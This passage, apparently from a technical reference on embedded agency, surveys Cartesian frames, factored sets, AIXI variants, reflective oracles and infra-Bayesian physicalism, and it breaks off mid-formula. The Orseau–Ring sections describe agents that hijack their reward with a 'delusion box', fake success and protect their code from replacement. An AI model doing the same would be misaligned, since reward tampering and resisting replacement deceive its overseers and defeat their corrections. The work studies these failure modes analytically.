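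Each frame in the sequence represents the agent from one time onwards, whereas Lewis's time-slices exist only at a moment. Garrabrant finds the longer-lived agent more natural, but he can also recover the slices. The agent from Monday onwards is a team of two, in which one member is the agent from Tuesday onwards and the other is the time-slice that makes Monday's choices.

He proves that as time passes, the agent's controllables can only shrink and its observables can only grow. The argument about control uses the team picture, in which the later agent chooses *x* and the earlier one chooses both *x* and *y*. If some *x* guarantees a property whatever *y* and *z* are, the earlier agent can guarantee it by choosing that *x* with any *y*. The same holds for ruling a property out, so the earlier agent can control everything that the later one can.

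For observation, suppose the earlier agent observes a property *S*, and let $q_0$ and $q_1$ be two of the later agent's options. In each block *b*, $q_0$ and $q_1$ each select one of the earlier agent's options. Since the earlier agent observes *S*, it can follow one of these if *S* holds and the other if it doesn't. In every column, this combined option has the same outcome as one of the two, and their outcomes agree on everything settled by the later time, so the combined option also belongs to *b*. Combining the options this way in every block gives the later agent the conditional policy it needs.

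Garrabrant calls time "a sort of ritual" in which an agent gives up control of the world and gains the ability to condition on it. In the view he prefers, time separates possible worlds without eliminating any. The later Yosef still has instructions for both first digits, although only one digit was written. Garrabrant calls this kind of view *updateless*, in contrast to an *updateful* view, which eliminates worlds as the agent learns they are not actual. He is not certain that his account is the best one, and writes that he has only touched the surface of the subject.

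### What happens when the agent forgets

The theorem does not cover an agent whose observations shrink, because each partition in the sequence must refine the one before it. This requirement is reasonable for a partition that records what has happened, since the past stays settled, but an agent can lose its record of the past. There appears to be no published treatment of forgetting in Cartesian frames, so the calculations in the rest of this part are this reference's own. They apply Garrabrant's definition of externalising to agents that he does not discuss.

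An agent looks out of the window, sees whether it is raining, and forgets before it decides whether to take an umbrella, doing nothing in between. Its choice cannot depend on the weather, so its table has only the rows "umbrella" and "no umbrella", as if it had never looked. Externalising the weather does not reveal the moment of looking, because both rows agree about the weather in every column and so fall into a single block. Choosing one option from a single block is the same as choosing a row, so the table does not change. Rain is still not observable, because the frame represents what the agent can do with information, and this agent could do nothing with it before forgetting.

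Suppose Yosef forgets his first digit before he writes the third, though he still sees Zoe's. He has two choices of first digit and four ways to respond to Zoe, so his table has the same eight rows as before. Externalising the first digit again gives sixteen options, one of which is "make the third digit match the first". Yosef cannot follow this rule because he has forgotten the first digit. Externalising wrongly treats him as remembering it, because the definition lets the later agent choose a different option in each block, which amounts to assuming that the agent can tell which block it is in.

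We can compare two drivers on the highway from the bar, leaving randomised policies aside. The first has full memory and three distinct options. He can leave at the first exit and end up in the disastrous area, continue and leave at the second exit to get home, or continue past both and reach the motel. Nothing else affects the outcome, so his table has a single column. What happened at the first exit separates the disastrous-area world from the home and motel worlds. Externalising it leaves him with two options.

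| | left at the first exit | passed the first exit |
|---|---|---|
| exit at the second | disastrous area | home |
| continue | disastrous area | motel |

The absent-minded driver starts with only two rows, "exit", which leads to the disastrous area, and "continue", which leads to the motel. Each row is in its own block, so there is only one way to choose one option from each block.

| | left at the first exit | passed the first exit |
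|---|---|---|
| the only option | disastrous area | motel |

His later self therefore has no choice of its own. "Continue" covers both exits, so once his action at the first is part of the environment, he has nothing left to decide at the second. Yet like the bystander, this later self "observes" every property, including whether he has passed the first exit, which he cannot tell. The theorem still holds, since his observables have grown, but only because he has no choices left that missing information could restrict.

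The umbrella agent and the driver each have the table of a better-informed agent with some rows deleted. The driver lacks "continue and then leave", and the umbrella agent lacks the two policies that depend on the weather. Each is an additive subagent of the agent it would have been with a working memory. A frame represents forgetting and a vow in the same way, so the table does not show whether the agent lost the missing options or gave them up.

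The difference matters if agents can influence what they remember. Piccione and Rubinstein accept that real people can, but they forbid external memory aids to avoid weighing the benefits of more memory against its drawbacks. If the driver could tie a knot in his handkerchief as he passed the first exit, he would regain the missing row. *Conditional Recall* (2025) considers the opposite case, in which agents can commit to forgetting. For example, several instances of a language model could each hold private information, check one another's reasoning for leaks, and commit to forgetting the exchange. The paper uses extensive-form games, which are decision trees with several players. A frame could represent such a commitment by deleting rows, but this would leave the columns unchanged, so it would not by itself show another player behaving differently because the agent will forget.

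### Deriving time from independence

Garrabrant introduced his next framework in MIRI's talk *Finite Factored Sets* (2021), as part of an attempt at a theory of agents embedded in the environment they are optimising. The framework itself does not start from an agent. In the AXRP interview he explains it in terms of questions. A partition of a set corresponds to a question about its members, such as "what is the first bit?" A *factorisation* is a collection of questions such that every combination of answers picks out exactly one member. For example, there are 32 strings of five bits, and the five questions asking for each bit form a factorisation of them. Whether the first two bits match is also a question, but it is derived from two of the basic ones.

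Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored Space Models*, recast this in terms of probability. A *factored space* is a product of finite sets,

$$\Omega = \Omega_1 \times \dots \times \Omega_k,$$

and one can think of each factor as an independent source of randomness. The *history* $\mathcal{H}(X)$ of a variable *X* is the smallest set of factors that together determine its value. Time follows from the histories:

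$$X \text{ is before } Y \iff \mathcal{H}(X) \subseteq \mathcal{H}(Y).$$

If the values of the factors became known one by one, in any order, *X* would never be settled later than *Y*. Two variables are *structurally independent* if their histories have no factor in common. The main theorem is that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. It also covers independence given a third variable. Statistical independence under only some of these distributions is not enough. With two fair coins, whether they match is statistically independent of how the first one lands, but the histories overlap, and the independence disappears if the second coin is slightly biased.

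The usual alternative is a causal graph, with variables as nodes and arrows for direct influence. Such graphs can fail when one variable is computed from others. Let *X* be a list of measurements, *Y* their average, and *Z* the average plus some random noise. Once either *X* or *Y* is known, the other adds no information about *Z*. No graph represents this and also shows that *Z* depends on *X* and *Y* together. This matters for embedded agents because an agent's model of the world may be a coarse version of the world. When a causal graph fits, one can build a factored space from it, and "before" then agrees with the order of the arrows.

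*Factored Space Models* does not discuss memory, but its method of turning a graph into a factored space distinguishes the two Yosefs. The calculation here is again this reference's own. Each variable gets one factor for every combination of values of the variables that directly influence it. Yosef's first digit needs one factor, and Zoe's needs two, since she may respond to either first digit. If Yosef remembers his first digit, the third digit depends on both earlier ones and needs four factors, for a total of seven. If he forgets it, the third digit depends only on Zoe's and needs two, for a total of five. In the five-factor space, the first and third digits are structurally independent given Zoe's. Only a Yosef who remembers can toss a coin for the first digit and then repeat the result whatever Zoe writes. The eight-row table is the same for both Yosefs because it contains no probabilities.

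Even so, the five-factor space would equally well describe a case where a third person, who had seen only Zoe's digit, wrote the last digit. It treats the forgetful Yosef as a team of two, much as Isbell's interpretation treats a forgetful agent as an organisation. Its order of time also differs from clock order. A memory that has been wiped blank depends on no factor, so it counts as earlier than the memory of rain it replaced.

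The method cannot represent Piccione and Rubinstein's absent-minded driver, who randomizes independently at each exit but must use the same probabilities each time. If each exit has its own factor, his probabilities can differ between exits, because a factored space cannot require two factors to have the same distribution. If both exits share a single factor, he always does the same thing at each and never gets home.

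## Universal learning agents placed inside the world they predict

Universal artificial intelligence is a theory that begins with learning, whereas Cartesian frames and factored spaces give an agent no way to learn what kind of world it is in. Cartesian frames contain no probabilities, and factored spaces specify which variables are independent but not how likely any outcome is. The theory's central model is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as an ideal agent for *reinforcement learning*, the problem of collecting as much reward as possible from an unknown environment.

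At each step *t*, AIXI takes an act $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$. A hypothesis $\nu$ about the environment gives a probability for each sequence of percepts, given the acts so far. AIXI combines all computable hypotheses into one mixture,

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}),$$

in which simpler hypotheses have larger weights $w_\nu$. ("Computable" is loose here, since it is enough that a program can approximate the probabilities from below.) To choose an act, AIXI looks ahead to some final step *m* and starts on the best plan:

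$$a_t \in \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \xi(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m})\,(r_t + \dots + r_m).$$

The dualism enters at the double bar. Acts appear to its right as inputs to every hypothesis, so no hypothesis gives them a probability. AIXI can learn that pressing a certain button leads to low reward, but it has no hypothesis in which pressing the button changes how it chooses afterwards. The planning formula includes the same assumption, since every later "max" is valid only if the agent is still running and still picks the best act. AIXI is also missing from its own hypotheses because, as *Embedded Agency* points out, they cover only computable environments and AIXI is not computable. It therefore has no exact hypothesis for a world that contains itself or another AIXI.

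### Predicting one's own acts

The most direct repair is to have the hypotheses predict the acts as well. Researchers usually assumed without proof that this would fail, according to Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Their *joint AIXI* treats the whole history $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots$ as one sequence. Its mixture $\xi_U$ ranges over computable distributions $\nu_i$ for such sequences. If *h* is the history before step *t*, joint AIXI predicts the next percept by

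$$\xi_U(e_t \mid h\,a_t) = \sum_i \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h\,a_t)}{\xi_U(h\,a_t)}\;\nu_i(e_t \mid h\,a_t).$$

The fraction is the current weight of hypothesis *i*. In AIXI, this weight depends only on how well the hypothesis has predicted percepts. In joint AIXI, it also depends on how well the hypothesis predicts the agent's actions, including the one the agent is now considering.

Suppose two hypotheses remain, with equal weight. Under the first, the agent presses a button with probability 0.9 and gets a reward of 1. Under the second, it presses with probability 0.1 and gets nothing. Pressing the button doesn't affect the reward under either hypothesis, so AIXI would expect 0.5 from either act. Joint AIXI expects 0.9 if it presses and 0.1 if it doesn't, so it presses. Wyeth and Hutter classify this way of choosing as a sequential form of EDT.

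They then consider one of the simplest possible environments, in which the agent outputs a bit and receives the same bit as its reward. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture assigns to the correct rewards falls towards zero. This follows from an earlier theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before it. The sequence cannot be computable, but the rewards are still trivial for a person to predict.

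AIXI's own mixture cannot fail in this way. The copying environment is one of its hypotheses and predicts every reward with certainty, so the probability the mixture assigns to the true rewards never falls below that hypothesis's prior weight. In joint AIXI, a hypothesis must also predict the actions. If a hypothesis treats the actions as fair coin tosses that the world then copies, the probability it assigns to the history halves with every toss, so it is not guaranteed to keep its posterior weight relative to other hypotheses.

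Some programs run forever without producing another symbol, so the probabilities that $\xi_U$ gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than one. *Solomonoff normalisation* corrects this by dividing each probability by their sum. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised mixture learns every deterministic environment in which the history never ends. Its probability for the correct next percept tends to one, even if an adversary picks the acts. This result also helps to locate the fault in the original mixture, which must give the wrong bit almost no probability when the normalised mixture is nearly certain of the right one. The rest of what the original mixture withholds from the right bit goes to the possibility that the history stops there.

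Both theorems concern prediction under acts chosen by an adversary. Wyeth and Hutter study this worst case because joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, which makes it difficult to guarantee anything about its acts. But joint AIXI picks its own acts and may never pick a sequence that makes its predictions fail, so they do not know whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments. They also leave open whether the normalised version learns environments that involve chance, though they think it unlikely. The positive theorem covers only the percepts that follow acts the agent takes, so an agent could predict those perfectly and still be wrong about what would follow the acts it rejects.

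Wyeth and Hutter mention another mixture that avoids the failure. It combines environments, each obtained from a joint distribution by keeping only its predictions of percepts given the history and the latest act. Hypotheses therefore gain or lose weight only according to how well they predict percepts. This mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI gives it, so the copying environment cannot make it fail.

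### Belonging to the class of things one can model

Joint AIXI has trouble because its hypotheses do not include the process that generates its acts. Catt and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with Self-AIXI, which keeps one mixture over environments and another over policies, any of which might be its own. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that Self-AIXI updates the second mixture according to how well each policy has predicted the agent's acts. For each available act, Self-AIXI estimates the reward of taking it and then behaving as it predicts it will, and it takes the act with the highest estimate. It therefore plans one step ahead, whereas AIXI plans to the end. Its priors treat policy and environment as independent, so its acts give it no evidence about the world.

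*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) states that the original argument that Self-AIXI eventually performs optimally rested on unjustified assumptions. It proposes making the agent explore at random with a small probability ε at each step, which allows a proof that the agent comes close to optimal. The forced trials with the $5 and $10 bills use the same method.

Self-AIXI also needs a class of policies that contains its own best policy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a case of the *grain of truth problem*, which Kalai and Lehrer posed in 1993. The problem is whether several players, each following the best policy given its beliefs about the others' policies, can all assign positive probability to the policies the others actually follow. Adding a missing policy to one player's class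 changes that player's beliefs and so its best policy, which may then be missing from another player's class. The class therefore has to be large enough from the start to contain the best policies that result from it.

*Reflective oracles*, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, make such lists possible. One can ask the oracle whether a given program, which may itself consult the oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below, and it may answer at random if the two are equal.

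The oracle's freedom to randomise avoids the usual contradiction. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answers yes, the program outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program outputs 1, so either answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle may answer randomly.

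If the hypotheses are all programs that can query the oracle, then a program with the oracle can also compute a mixture of them. It can compare two acts under that mixture with one more query, so it can find the best act. The ideal agent for this class therefore belongs to it. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the resulting class of policies includes every computable policy and the optimal policies for every reasonable prior over the class.

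They also prove that players who hold beliefs of this kind and know the game they are repeating approach a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. If the players do not know the game, the proof requires *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true.

There is a *limit-computable* reflective oracle, which means that a program can produce guesses that converge on its answers, though nobody can tell from the guesses how close they are. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a better computability result than anyone has shown for AIXI itself, and they think the version of AIXI built on reflective oracles is perhaps underappreciated. They also name a serious limitation, which is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat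 improvements to itself. The agent also keeps the fixed channel for actions and percepts and a complete record of both.

### Universes that contain the agent

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues combine the joint predictions of joint AIXI with a solution to the grain of truth problem in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Their hypotheses are *universes*, each describing how the agent and its environment behave together. For the hypothesis class, they construct a *reflective universal inductor*, a prediction model that can consistently predict universes containing agents that use the same model. It is an alternative to the reflective oracle.

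The main addition concerns what an agent learns from its own actions. Two agents are *functionally similar* if knowing one's policy gives information about the other's, for instance because they are copies of one program or independently found the same solution to a task. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so a prior that favours short descriptions gives it more weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy and its environment always share some information. An agent that plays a prisoner's dilemma against its copy can therefore treat its own cooperation as evidence that the copy cooperates. In their framework, this evidential reasoning follows from the preference for simple hypotheses and doesn't have to be added as a separate rule.

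Universal learning agents that are part of the world they predict can be in two kinds of equilibrium. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of other agents. In an *embedded equilibrium*, each policy is the best response to the actual similarities between agents. Agents whose hypotheses include the true universe approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, but they approach an embedded equilibrium only under further conditions.

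The gap between the two matters for decision theory because the guarantee that beliefs converge on the truth covers only histories that the agents' actual policies generate. An agent that never cooperates gets no data about what would accompany its cooperation, even if it knows that it is part of the world it predicts. Its beliefs on that point may therefore stay wrong forever, and defection may stay its best response to them.

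### When the world can rewrite the agent's code

All these agents predict themselves, but their surroundings still cannot damage them. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed this protection in a series of papers. The first, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011), lets the environment read the agent's code and lets the agent change that code. Orseau and Ring devised the Simpleton Gambit to test whether an agent would alter itself to its own detriment. As LessWrong describes it, the agent is offered a larger reward than it could get any other way, provided that it makes itself unable to act again except by some default. An agent that maximises utility accepts. If it was mistaken about the offer, it ends up with very little and cannot recover.

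In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt and colleagues (2016) conclude that an agent's ability to change its own code is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of those changes and judges the future by its current utility function.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, go further and let the environment write the agent's code as well as read it. As part of its action, the agent proposes its next program, and the environment returns a percept and the program that will actually run. A separate, infinitely fast device still executes that program. They also give the agent a *delusion box*, which lets it replace its own inputs. Their arguments are mostly informal, and they label their results "statements" instead of theorems.

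Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent uses the box to give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If it expects an average reward of *r* without the box, it starts using the box no later than when the probability it assigns to the box's existence exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), which is two thirds when *r* is one half. From then on, it can gain only more time. Ring and Orseau show this in a simplified case where the environment can only leave the agent's program alone or replace it with one that always outputs zero. In this case, an optimal reinforcement-learning agent that knows its environment behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code.

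Three other agents differ in what they value. A goal-seeking agent, which wants its observations to meet some condition, may find a safe place first and then use the box to fake success. A prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its inputs correctly, so it uses the box to make them predictable. It then can't see threats, and it makes prediction errors whenever it looks at the real world. A knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many hypotheses about the environment as it can. It avoids the box, where it would learn nothing, but still protects its code so it can keep learning.

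### When the world can rewrite the agent's memory

In 2012 Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, took up memory separately, leaving the code safe. At each step the environment outputs the agent's entire memory for the next step,

$$m_{t+1} = o_t,$$

and the agent at first trusts whatever it finds there. Orseau and Ring call the memories *true* if each contains one entry for every past step and extends the one before it without changing anything. Otherwise they are *counterfeit*.

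A deterministic agent can test its memory for forgeries in one way, by working out what it would have done at each point in the record and comparing this with the recorded action. If any action differs, the memory is false. This test catches some forgeries but not all. Suppose the environment lets the record grow normally for ten steps, then erases the last five, replaces the final remaining observation with a different one, and repeats the process. The record keeps growing, and every action in it is one the agent would have taken. Yet the agent loses half of its experience, and the environment gains information about how the agent responds to observations it no longer remembers.

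This trick leaves the record too short, so an agent with a reliable clock would notice. Orseau and Ring therefore ask which agents an environment could fool indefinitely with records of the right length. They again offer arguments instead of full proofs.

The prediction-seeking agent is easy to fool. In an environment that always shows it 0, or one that always shows it 1, the agent soon settles into behaviour that a program can reproduce. A deceptive environment can wait until then and write a complete false history for each case, including the actions the agent would have taken. It can then switch the agent's memory between the two histories at every step, and both will pass the agent's test.

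The reinforcement-learning agent can be deceived in the same way, because in some environments it stops exploring and its behaviour becomes computable. Encrypting its memories would help only in environments that let it write to its memory.

The knowledge-seeking agent does better. If another program could always predict its acts, an environment could make some fact discoverable only through an act the agent never takes, and the agent would never learn that fact. But this agent does eventually learn its environment, so its acts cannot stay predictable. Orseau and Ring argue that an environment can therefore alter the agent's memory only finitely many times without the agent detecting it. They note that an environment might still transform an existing record into a different consistent one without predicting the acts in it.

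An editable memory also changes which policies are good. Orseau and Ring describe an environment that gives the agent the same memory and no reward at the first two steps. From the third step on, it keeps giving that memory and no reward for as long as the agent repeats its second act. A different act earns a reward of 1. A deterministic agent, which is absentminded in the game theorists' sense, finds the same memory at every step, so it always acts the same way and never earns anything. With two acts available, an agent that chooses by tossing a coin earns one half per step on average.

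The test for false memories works because a deterministic agent can check what it would have done, but some environments reward only agents that randomise. Orseau and Ring ask how a random agent could verify its past, and what would be left of the test if the environment could also alter the agent's code, but they don't answer either question.

### Judging from a memory that may be false

An agent that knows all this should treat its memory as evidence rather than as a record. For this case, Orseau and Ring seek the ex ante optimal policy, with each memory state *m* as an information set. That policy does not specify how likely the agent is to be in each environment when its memory is *m*. The agent also doesn't know how many steps have passed.

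They begin with an agent that only watches. Let $w_q$ be the prior weight of environment *q* and $\gamma_t$ a discount that makes later steps count less, with sum Γ. The probability of memory *m* at an unknown time is

$$\rho^*(m) = \sum_q w_q\, \frac{1}{\Gamma} \sum_{t\,:\,q \text{ outputs } m \text{ at } t} \gamma_t.$$

Suppose two environments have equal prior weight, and the discount starts at 1/2 and halves at each step. The first environment produces *m* at every step, so it contributes 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. The second produces *m* only at the third step, so it contributes 1/8. An agent that finds itself with *m* should therefore consider the first environment eight times as likely as the second.

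This depends on counting every occurrence of *m*. Orseau and Ring consider counting only the first occurrence in each environment, which would make the discount unnecessary, but they doubt that this gives the right probability in general. The discount keeps the sum finite, and there is no deeper justification for giving more weight to early steps.

The calculation becomes much harder once the agent acts. To evaluate an act, it must work out what it will do next. Its next self will not remember the present, so that self must consider every past it might have had, including what the agent did in each one. Reasoning about the future therefore requires reasoning about the past, and the reverse, without end. Orseau and Ring break the circle by giving all sequences of past acts of the same length equal weight:

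$$\rho^*(m) = \sum_{\substack{q,\,t,\,a_{1:t}\,:\\ q(a_{1:t})_t = m}} w_q\, \frac{\gamma_t}{\Gamma\,|A|^t},$$

where |*A*| is the number of available acts and $q(a_{1:t})_t$ is the memory that *q* outputs after those acts.

The drawback is that the agent ignores what it knows about itself. In the "copycat" environment, the memory is a list of the agent's past acts, each 0 or 1. Suppose the memory is twenty ones. Only one of the 2²⁰ possible sequences of acts produces this, so the formula reduces the copycat environment's weight by a factor of about a million relative to an environment that prints ones whatever the agent does. But an agent that always outputs 1 would be certain to have this memory in the copycat environment, so the formula penalises that environment for acts the agent would never have taken.

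Orseau and Ring write that the problem may be intractable and that their solution may be the best hope for it. They also suggest there may be "no perfect, canonical way" to assign these probabilities. Philosophers and game theorists disagree over the same problem in much smaller examples, where the agent knows the whole decision tree and has forgotten only where it is in the tree.

### An agent that the world computes

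*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012), the companion paper, removes the remaining protections in two stages. The first places the agent's code and memory together in the environment. At each step the agent's current program $\pi_t$ proposes a successor, and the environment returns the program that actually comes next. Because the environment can recognise the agent's code, for any reinforcement-learning agent there is an environment that gives it no reward and gives every other agent the maximum. No reinforcement-learning agent can therefore do as well as every other in all environments.

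In the second stage they remove the external device that was still running the agent. The world computes the agent, using whatever time and memory the world provides. Acts and percepts disappear from the formula, which leaves only a sequence of strings $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$, the contents of the agent's part of the world at each step:

$$\begin{aligned}
\pi^* &= \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1),\\
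V(\pi_{<t}) &= \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr].
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\rho$ is the best available estimate of how the world behaves, *u* assigns a utility to each sequence of strings, and $\gamma_t$ is again a discount. The set $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ contains the strings of at most $\tilde l$ bits, where $\tilde l$ can be thought of as the length of the longest program the designers are willing to write. Unlike AIXI's formula, which maximises at every step, this one maximises only over the first string, and the world determines the later strings.

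Orseau and Ring illustrate the formula with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed local rule. The agent begins as a square block of cells, part of which forms a pattern called its "heart". Utility is 1 at each step while the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy it. The best initial block is the one whose heart lasts longest on average. If the square is large enough, the best block may have to learn about its surroundings and respond to them, but it does not need to represent the utility function. The heart may drift away from the original square, and the boundary between agent and environment may vanish soon after the first step.

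This model drops all four assumptions of the standard loop. Forgetting needs no special treatment because it is just one way the string can change. Self-reference doesn't need any either, because Orseau and Ring rank initial strings by how well they do and leave the best one to reason about itself as much as is useful. But the formula contains no beliefs or choices of the agent. Orseau and Ring accept that only the programmers who set the initial string make genuine choices, and that these programmers are also part of the world.

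Wyeth and Hutter grant that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they object that it assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. The objection has force because AIXI's formula specifies how to learn and plan, while Orseau and Ring's formula only ranks strings once someone has supplied $\rho$ and *u*, without indicating how a good string is structured internally. Orseau and Ring write that they greatly lack insight into $\rho$, and that for narrow applications their framework might be a step backwards because it hides the loop of actions and observations.

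The model offers a standard for judging agent designs. Anyone who builds an agent chooses its initial program and then leaves it in a world that can alter it, and a design that looks ideal under AIXI's assumptions may do badly by this measure. The model can also be used to state precisely questions that the standard loop cannot express, such as where an agent ends and its environment begins, when the agent has died, and what process most probably produced it.

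Other researchers have added the missing structure. In *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) use a similar model to study agents that approve a change to themselves only when they can find a proof in its favour. They warn that an agent's reasoning becomes inconsistent if it can prove too much about its successors, while an agent that can prove too little rejects obviously good changes.

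In this model, someone must still specify which part of the world is the agent at the first step, and utility depends on the strings found there. Infra-Bayesian physicalism instead starts from hypotheses stated without reference to an observer. Wyeth and Hutter set it aside as a more extreme departure from AIXI.

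## Hypotheses about the world that do not mention an observer

A physical theory describes fields, particles and how they change. It does not label any collection of particles as "me" or specify what a robot's camera will show when the robot turns its head. To test the theory against its own observations, an agent therefore needs a rule linking the two.

A learner that predicts only its own input stream, as AIXI does, needs no separate rule for comparing its hypotheses with its data, because the hypotheses are already about its percepts. The drawback is dualism, since every hypothesis is stated from the learner's point of view. A hypothesis that uses physics must contain both the laws of nature and a translation from particles into pixels.

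Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, argue that framing hypotheses in terms of a learner's observations distorts its reasoning. If someone throws a towel over the learner's camera, every pixel goes black. This event is so simple to describe in pixels that a hypothesis on which the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black is hardly more complex than ordinary physics, and the learner has to take it seriously. The event is far more complicated to describe in particles, and no physicist would expect a towel to alter a constant of nature. The learner also treats its own existence as given, so it can't count a theory's explanation of that existence as support for the theory, as we do with evolution.

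### Bridge hypotheses

The older proposal keeps the linking rule and lets the agent learn it. *Naturalized induction* (Kollin, Bensinger and colleagues, 2014) sets the problem of designing a reasoner that treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as reducible to the physical things it believes in. Part of the problem is finding reasonable prior probabilities for *bridge hypotheses*, which connect the agent's internal representations to those physical things. Each full hypothesis then combines a description of the world with a bridge, and the evidence bears on both.

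Suppose an agent believes it is one tile in a small grid of black, white and grey tiles, which change according to fixed local rules. It observes patches of cyan, yellow and magenta in groups of four, and guesses that each group shows its four neighbours. The simplest bridge between tiles and patches matches each colour to one shade, but the grid may then need complicated rules to produce the patches. A more complicated bridge may fit the same patches with simpler rules. The two hypotheses fit the same past patches but predict different future ones.

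The agent's prior has to set a trade-off between the complexity of the bridge and the complexity of the physics. If the prior does not penalize complicated bridges, the agent might conclude that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some elaborate experience. If the prior allows only the simplest bridges, the universe will seem to the agent to consist of objects shaped like its own experiences. Designers could avoid the trade-off by fixing one bridge in advance, but they may be wrong about how the hardware produces the agent's data, and the hardware may change.

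Kosoy and Appel object that specifying a bridge probably takes more information than specifying the laws of physics, which undermines the reason for preferring simple hypotheses. An agent that must learn its bridge from nothing would initially consider it about as plausible that it is a clump of dust in outer space as that it is a robot.

A thousand extra bits of description add only about a thousand bits' worth of mistakes for an ideal learner that predicts as AIXI does, but practical learners can do far worse. An agent that must guess an *n*-digit password to get any reward needs a hypothesis only *n* digits longer than the others, but the number of guesses required grows exponentially with *n*. When ordinary hypotheses need long bridges, unwelcome hypotheses with short ones also gain an advantage. If the agent considers that another being might be simulating it, that being could choose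 a simulation with a very short bridge, and the agent could become almost certain that it is in the simulation.

### Two logics

Another proposal leaves physics unchanged and gives the reasoner two logics. In the first, the meaning of a statement is a set of worlds, so the statement has the same truth value for everyone in a given world. In the second, the meaning of a statement is a set of *experiences*, where an experience is one complete combination of sensor readings. Such a statement is "here" for a reasoner whose present experience is in the set and "absent" for any other.

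Consider a world with three robots of the same design, each with a sensor for red light. Red light falls only on the northernmost robot. All three can hold the same complete and correct description of this world, including which robot the light falls on. "Some robot's sensor detects red" is true for all of them. "*My* sensor detects red" picks out a set of experiences rather than a set of worlds, because in this one world it is true for the northernmost robot and false for the other two. When the northernmost robot checks its sensor, it finds out which robot it is without learning anything new about the world. If the light fell on two robots, both would judge the statement true, and neither could tell which of the two it was.

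The second logic is coarser than Lewis's centred worlds, because an experience covers every position with the same sensor readings and so contains only what a reasoner could tell from them. A robot needs the first logic to exchange information with others and with its later self, and the second to interpret its sensors.

Statements about the future, such as "my sensor *will* detect red", are harder. The robot can search its description of the world for observers who remember its present experience, and check what they sense. But suppose someone will copy the robot, and later copy the copy, so that three robots end up with three different readings. If the robot divides its expectation equally at each copying, the original's final reading gets one half and the other two get a quarter each. If someone makes both copies at once, each reading gets a third. A robot that wanted to avoid the original's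 reading would therefore prefer to have both copies made at once, even though the three final readings are the same either way. The search also fails for an agent that is about to lose its memory, because no later observer will remember its present experience.

The two logics show that "my sensor detects red" is a different kind of statement from any in a physical theory. They don't explain how to connect the two kinds, because the example's description of the world lists robots and their readings, so someone has already translated from particles to sensors.

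### Beliefs about physics and programs together

Kosoy and Appel try to derive the translation. Their agent knows its own source code and searches the world for places where that code is running. This requires a precise account of what it means for a world to run a program, which they build from beliefs about physics and about the outputs of programs.

Let *R* be a finite set of programs and Σ a finite set of possible outputs. A *computational universe* is a function that assigns an output to every program, and

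$$\Gamma = \Sigma^R$$

is the set of all of them. Only one can be correct, but an agent that hasn't run the programs doesn't know which. (Programs that never halt also get an output. This does no harm because no observation could contradict it.) Let Φ be the set of possible physical histories. Each hypothesis may have its own Φ, so that one can describe the world in atoms and another in quantum fields. A hypothesis Θ is a joint belief about a computational universe *y* and a physical history *x*. If a computer is about to print a program's output, for example, the hypothesis links the number on the screen to the output, whatever it may be.

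These beliefs take their form from *infra-Bayesianism*, Kosoy and Appel's earlier theory for agents that cannot have an exact hypothesis about their surroundings, as is true of any agent smaller than its world. Where such an agent has no basis for choosing one probability distribution, which economists call *Knightian uncertainty*, it keeps a set of them and chooses the policy with the lowest expected loss in the worst case. For technical reasons, the members of the set are *contributions*, which are like distributions except that their weights may add up to less than one. The set must be closed and convex, and if it contains a contribution, it must contain every smaller one.

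The *bridge transform* takes the belief Θ about pairs (*y*, *x*) and returns a belief Br(Θ) about triples (*y*, α, *x*). The new element α is a set of computational universes, namely those that the physical history leaves open. If all the members of α give a program the same output, the world is running that program. If they disagree in every possible way, it isn't. A contribution θ belongs to Br(Θ) if it satisfies two conditions:

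$$\begin{aligned}
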